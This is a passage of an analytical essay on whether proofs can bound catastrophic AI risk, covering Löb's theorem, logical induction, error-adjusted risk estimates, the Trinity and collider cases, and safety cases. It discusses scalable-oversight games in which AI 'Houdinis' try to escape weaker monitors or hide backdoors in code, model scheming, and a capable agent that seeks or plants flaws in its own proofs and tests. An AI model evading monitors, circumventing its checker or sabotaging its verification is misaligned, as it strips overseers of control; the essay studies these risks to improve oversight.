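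Researchers have found constructions in which the chain never ends, but too much trust is also dangerous. In Yudkowsky's *procrastination paradox*, the goal is for a button to be pressed eventually, and each day's agent can press it or leave it to the next day's agent. An agent that fully trusted its own proof system could argue that tomorrow's agent will act only on a proof that someone will press the button, so it is fine to wait. Every agent reasons this way, and nobody ever presses the button. The paradox relies on agents always being able to put off the goal, which they can do with a liveness goal but not with a safety property.

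In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar extended the proof assistant HOL4 so that it can infer a statement from the fact that the statement has a proof in HOL. This requires an extra assumption that very large infinite sets exist. A hierarchy of such assumptions extends the method to systems that replace themselves, but people have to accept the assumptions. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't simply remove the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, since Andrew Critch showed in 2016 that a version of the theorem holds for proofs of bounded length.

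Another approach replaces proof with probability. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz studied systems that assign probabilities to statements, including statements about those same probabilities. Under their *reflection principle*, if the probability of a statement lies strictly between *a* and *b*, the system assigns probability 1 to the claim that it does.

Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than 0.5". If its probability were below 0.5, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to G. If it were above 0.5, the system would assign probability 1 to G being false, so G would have probability 0. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly 0.5. The system has access to this value to any desired precision but never exactly, and the remaining uncertainty avoids the paradox.

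Christiano and his co-authors proved that such an assignment of probabilities exists. Their proof doesn't provide a way to compute it or a rule for when an agent should approve a successor.

*Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives a computable algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. The algorithm treats the probabilities as market prices and adjusts them so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Its current probabilities come to agree with its predictions of its future ones, so if the expected value of its future probability for a statement is 90 percent, its current probability is roughly 90 percent too. It also assigns a probability approaching certainty to the claim that its axioms lead to no contradiction within any given computable length. But these results hold in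 the limit, with no useful guarantee of how long the learning takes, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. An agent using it could still be badly wrong about the one successor that matters, so logical induction doesn't yield a sound bound.

### A fixed agent and an agent that rewrites itself

Löb's theorem restricts what S can prove about itself. People who examine S from outside can assume that it is consistent, and if it is, its proofs of a program's safety properties are correct. Suppose S proved that a program never reaches a forbidden state, but the program reached one at step 500. Writing out the 500 steps would give S a proof that the program does reach one, so S would be inconsistent.

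Therefore, none of these theorems prevents people from checking a proof of the 0.1 percent claim for a fixed agent, a finite world model and a fixed time horizon. The practical limits are the size of the calculation and the accuracy of the world model.

An agent that rewrites itself is harder to verify. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next change will preserve its safety status. This is Rice's theorem applied to the change instead of the program. But a system can keep changing and still have a lasting certificate. Every day, the payment program could rewrite how it chooses between requests, and the proof would still hold as long as the test against the budget stayed the same. Gumbau Mezquita therefore goes too far in inferring that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have such a certificate.

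The same design could work for successors. An agent could change everything except a checker outside its control, which admits an action or a new version only with a proof in S. By induction, the guarantee then covers every generation, for anyone who accepts that S is consistent and that the agent can't get round the checker. If each proof allows some risk, all generations must share one risk budget. Gumbau Mezquita would say that such an agent has given up some generality, and it has, because it can't replace the checker or adopt stronger axioms without human approval. If it could approve those changes itself, it would need a reason to trust the new checker, and Löb's theorem would apply again.

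## How much should a proof of a tiny risk change our estimate?

Suppose someone proves that an agent's chance of killing everyone is at most one in a million, and a proof checker accepts the proof. One in a million still isn't the right estimate of the risk, because a premise might be false. For example, the world model might leave something out, or the specification might allow a catastrophe.

### Adding the chance of a mistake

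Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this. Let *X* be the catastrophe, and let *A* mean that the argument is sound:

`P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)`

A proof limits only P(*X* given *A*). Suppose this is one in a million, there is a 1 percent chance that some premise is wrong, and the risk in that case is 10 percent. The total is

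`0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00100099`

This is just over 0.1 percent, a thousand times the proved bound, so the claim narrowly fails.

The proved bound affects the total risk least. Tightening it to one in a billion leaves the total at 0.1 percent, while halving either the chance that a premise is wrong or the risk if one is wrong halves the total. The chance of a wrong premise is probably easier to work on, because people can recheck premises and test some of them. Ord and colleagues say that we have very little idea what value to give the risk if a premise is wrong.

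A rough way to judge how much a proof should change our estimate is to start from the risk we would have assigned without it. If learning that the proof is flawed would return us to that earlier estimate, then a proof with a 1 percent chance of a wrong premise can lower the estimate by a factor of about 100 at most, however small its bound. An estimate of 10 percent could fall only to about 0.1 percent, and one of 50 percent only to about 0.5 percent.

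A starting estimate of 10 percent is not unusually pessimistic. According to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade above 10 percent, though his estimate covers all AI systems, not one agent. Such figures are only expert judgements, but *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that doing nothing is also a choice and that risk managers routinely have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities.

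If an argument puts a risk at one in a million, uncertainty about the argument is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because almost any other figure is higher. Ord and colleagues also allow for errors in their own reasoning. In their example, a report gives a risk of one in a billion and their formula raises it to one in a million. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should stand, the average is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

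### How often do arguments fail?

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, each of which can fail separately.

Calculation errors are common even when lives depend on the answer. About 1 to 2 percent of drug doses given in hospitals are wrong. One check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in roughly 11 percent of statistical results. Journals retract about six papers in 100,000, but one analysis estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Many flawed papers never meet the standard for retraction, so the rate of serious flaws is presumably higher.

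The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 was a model failure. Its designers understood the physics but left out the contribution of one form of lithium. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a theory failure, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.

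A proof checker catches most calculation errors but cannot detect a missing reaction or an undiscovered source of heat. Fonseca's group found 16 bugs in three verified systems, all outside the verified protocols, in the surrounding code, the tools and the specifications. Given those results, a 1 percent chance of a wrong premise looks optimistic for an agent that acts in the world. Few of those bugs could have hurt anyone, though, and the formula accounts for that separately, in the risk given a mistake.

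### Igniting the atmosphere

Several times, scientists have had to ask whether an experiment might end the world. Before the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, physicists worried that its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere.

According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), the physicist Emil Konopinski showed that this could not happen, though Enrico Fermi was still jokingly taking bets on it hours before the test. Konopinski and two colleagues wrote up a calculation in 1946, which may differ from the wartime one. It goes roughly like this:

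1. Assume that nitrogen nuclei react every time they meet, which exaggerates the energy released.
2. Calculate how much energy the hot electrons lose as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent.
3. Compare the two at every temperature.

The losses always exceed the gains. The ratio of losses to gains, which the report calls the safety factor, falls as the air gets hotter and reaches about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. To heat a large enough ball of air to that temperature, a bomb would have to split about 1,500 tonnes of nuclear material, even if all the energy went into the air. The Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started".

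Assuming the worst about the nuclei is an overapproximation, so nobody needed to know the real reaction rate. But the safety factor gives only the margin within the model, not the probability that the model is wrong. The report mentions a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and recommends further work because the argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis.

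The famous probability came from Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory. In an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could find no calculation that might have produced this figure. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Compton never corrected the interview, so he probably did give the figure, but it seems to have had no calculation behind it.

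### Bounds for particle colliders

A later case is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which began operating at Brookhaven in New York State in 2000. Some people feared that it might create a *strangelet*, a clump of hypothetical matter that would convert every nucleus it touched into more of the same matter until it had consumed the Earth.

The main empirical reply is the *cosmic-ray argument*. Fast particles from space have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years, some with more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would be gone.

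The argument has a gap, because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would hit the Moon at great speed and might break up, while one made by two beams meeting head-on could be nearly at rest. Arnon Dar and colleagues tried to close this gap by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets these collisions produced, new stars would absorb them, and the stars would then explode. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often.

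Dar's group put the risk below two in 100 million over the collider's planned ten years. Wit Busza's group, which wrote Brookhaven's safety report, used the Moon to get bounds from two in 100 billion to one in 100,000, depending on how cautious the assumptions were. Busza's group also had theoretical reasons to think strangelets were harmless. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that the group's report called a catastrophe "firmly excluded" by theory alone.

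Kent objects that these bounds are not small for a risk of this kind. With six billion people alive, a two in 100 million chance of killing everyone means 120 expected deaths, and a one in 100,000 chance means 60,000. Kent calculates that matching official policy on radiation would require a risk below about one in 10^15 per year, even if future generations are given no weight. The physicists also misread their own numbers. Dar's group wrote that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years, but their bound of two in a billion per year adds up to 100 percent over that time. The first version of Busza's report said that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Busza's group withdrew such remarks after Kent complained.

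These figures are upper bounds, so the real risk may be zero, as Kent stresses. But the bounds depend on assumptions to which nobody had assigned a level of confidence. Kent's companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, calls even a one-in-a-million chance of error alarmingly high when the aim is to exclude a global catastrophe.

Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument by Dar's group. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3 percent. That possibility adds more risk than the bound, unless the chance of disaster given a mistake is below about one in 1.5 million.

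In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a mistake in the argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. They corrected for this using the age of the Earth relative to other planets, and got a bound of one in a trillion per year. The collider still looked safe after the correction, but it had already been running for five years on the basis of a flawed argument.

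Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano responded in 2008 with three arguments in sequence. Such black holes should evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have created charged ones that became trapped inside the Earth. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Three arguments are much safer than one if they don't all depend on the same premise.

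Giddings and Mangano published no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a figure below one in 10^40 in a talk. The chance of an error in the reasoning must be far larger than that. Ord and colleagues calculate that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the probability of disaster given an unsound argument must be below 0.15 percent. That may well be true, since no accepted theory predicts such a disaster, but they want an argument for it.

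### What physicists had that AI developers lack

The risks from the Trinity test and particle colliders were easier to assess than those from superintelligent agents. The relevant physics was largely known, and the question came down to a few quantities, such as energy gained and lost. Collider physicists could also point to billions of years of natural collisions, but there is no comparable natural record for superintelligent agents.

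The physicists also faced no adversary. If the 1946 report overlooked some way for air to burn, nothing would have tried to exploit the oversight. A capable agent with harmful goals might search for the premise that its developers got wrong, which raises the risk given a mistake. The agent may also help to write the model, the proof or the tests, and could then introduce mistakes deliberately.

### The Compton constant

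Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligence, as Compton is supposed to have calculated the probability that the Trinity nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. This probability of losing control is called the *Compton constant*. *The Comet is Visible and Almost Nobody is Looking Up* (gcoleman86, 2026), a post in a personal newsletter, says that no AI company had published one as of July 2026. In September 2026, Tegmark told CBS News that an unrestricted race to build superintelligent robots would make the probability "way above 50%".

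The term comes from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote. The paper gives Compton's figure as three in 100,000, ten times the figure Kent reports. It studies whether a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one. Language models of different strengths play games in which a *Guard* tries to stop a *Houdini*, and each model receives an Elo rating in each role, as in chess. If a Houdini is rated 400 points above a Guard, the Guard's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 percent.

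They then ask whether a chain of supervisors would do better, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, and a chain helps only if the game favours the supervisor. If a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability are evenly matched, and the final Houdini is 400 points stronger than the first Guard, checking it directly succeeds 9 percent of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 24 percent of the time, so both succeed only 6 percent of the time. If the game instead gives Guards a 400-point advantage, a direct check succeeds 50 percent of the time and the two-step chain succeeds 58 percent of the time.

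These are the estimates for the best chain when the final Houdini is 400 points stronger in general ability:

| Game | The Guard's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

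The debate result is barely better than guessing. Still, a 90 percent failure rate in a game does not mean a 90 percent chance of losing control. In Wargames the models only described their escape plans, and another model decided what happened. Researchers instructed the Houdinis to misbehave, and the hidden flaws were often obvious to people. The calculation also treats mistakes at different links as independent, though they may be related. Engels and colleagues call the work a first small step and say that estimating the Compton constant would require more realistic games.

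They also propose a *control half-life*, the time until the cumulative risk of losing control reaches 50 percent. If the risk is 10 percent a month, the half-life is under seven months, and at 0.1 percent it is 58 years.

A later attempt, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), combines several easy-to-run behavioural tests into one score. The score correlates at 0.84 with how often models fail in long simulations where they pursue harmful goals and evade monitoring. This makes it useful for ranking models by risk, but a correlation stays the same if every failure rate is multiplied by 100. Even a perfect correlation would therefore not show whether the real risk is 0.1 percent or 10 percent.

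### Safety cases

Regulators in other industries rarely rely on a single proof or test. They often ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

The developer starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. For the extinction claim, these might include:

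- The risk is below the limit in the world model, supported by a checked proof.
- The world model allows everything the agent could really bring about, supported by audits and experiments.
- The specification excludes every catastrophe, supported by expert review.
- The agent that runs is the one in the proof, supported by security checks.

Reviewers then look for *defeaters*, which are reasons why a step might fail. This lets them challenge the premises of a proof one at a time.

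Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in such an argument. They took a fragment of a published case that an AI system lacks the ability to help with serious cyberattacks, which had seven parts that all had to be true. Whether we add up the doubts about each part or multiply the confidence in each, 95 percent confidence in the whole requires about 99.3 percent in each part. The 99 percent in the example at the start of this section would require about 99.86 percent in each part.

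They think such confidence would be very hard to achieve, particularly for judgements about the future, and harder still for a full case than for a fragment. Several different arguments for the same claim could help, as with the black holes. To make the scores repeatable, they had language models play a panel of experts and estimate each probability. That makes the process easier to inspect, but models trained on similar data could make the same mistake.

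Google DeepMind published a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that severe harm would require both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of the model's own situation, and that tests showed the model didn't have both. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which describes their review, praises the case as unusually explicit but finds that it never defines "severe harm" and that one of its main premises is not established. In 2024, a single faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. That was an accident, but it shows that a harmful change can get past ordinary oversight without any stealth. Two of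 the reviewers also tried to weigh the evidence formally, and found the exercise valuable but the resulting numbers not directly useful.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) built a trial case for a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. They judged the case too immature to support a confidence figure. They also warn that AI can now write a coherent safety case that nobody understands, and propose testing whether the person who approves a system can explain the case, challenge it and predict what the system will do.

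Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that developers of frontier AI tend to write a safety case at the end, to argue that tests of a finished model found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers begin theirs at the design stage, and an aeroplane is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. A case written only to justify a release can become what safety engineers call "paper safety". That criticism applies less to a system designed around a proof, since its designers have to state their assumptions before they can prove anything.

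### Yudkowsky and Soares on proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone, do not ask for a proof of safety. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they say that such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, because we might be wrong about how the world works. Their example is *rowhammer*, an attack on computer memory. A proof about the circuit diagram may show that no program can change a certain memory cell without writing to it, but rapidly changing the cells on either side can electrically alter its contents. In Ord and colleagues' terms, this is an error in the model, since the calculation is correct.

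They add that a proof would probably not be worthwhile even if it were possible, and that society should take justified risks. They object to superintelligence because they expect it to end in disaster, not because nobody has ruled out a small chance of one. They compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff, where the driver should stop rather than worry about faulty seatbelts.

If they are right, the risk given a wrong premise is close to 100 percent, so a proof with a 1 percent chance of a wrong premise would still leave a risk of about 1 percent. That would be a huge improvement on near-certain death, but still ten times the 0.1 percent limit. Their argument could be wrong too, but a high estimate is much less sensitive to error than a tiny one. If an argument puts the risk at 95 percent and has a one in five chance of being unsound, the risk is still at least 76 percent. Someone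 who rejects their conclusion therefore has to think the argument is very likely to be unsound.
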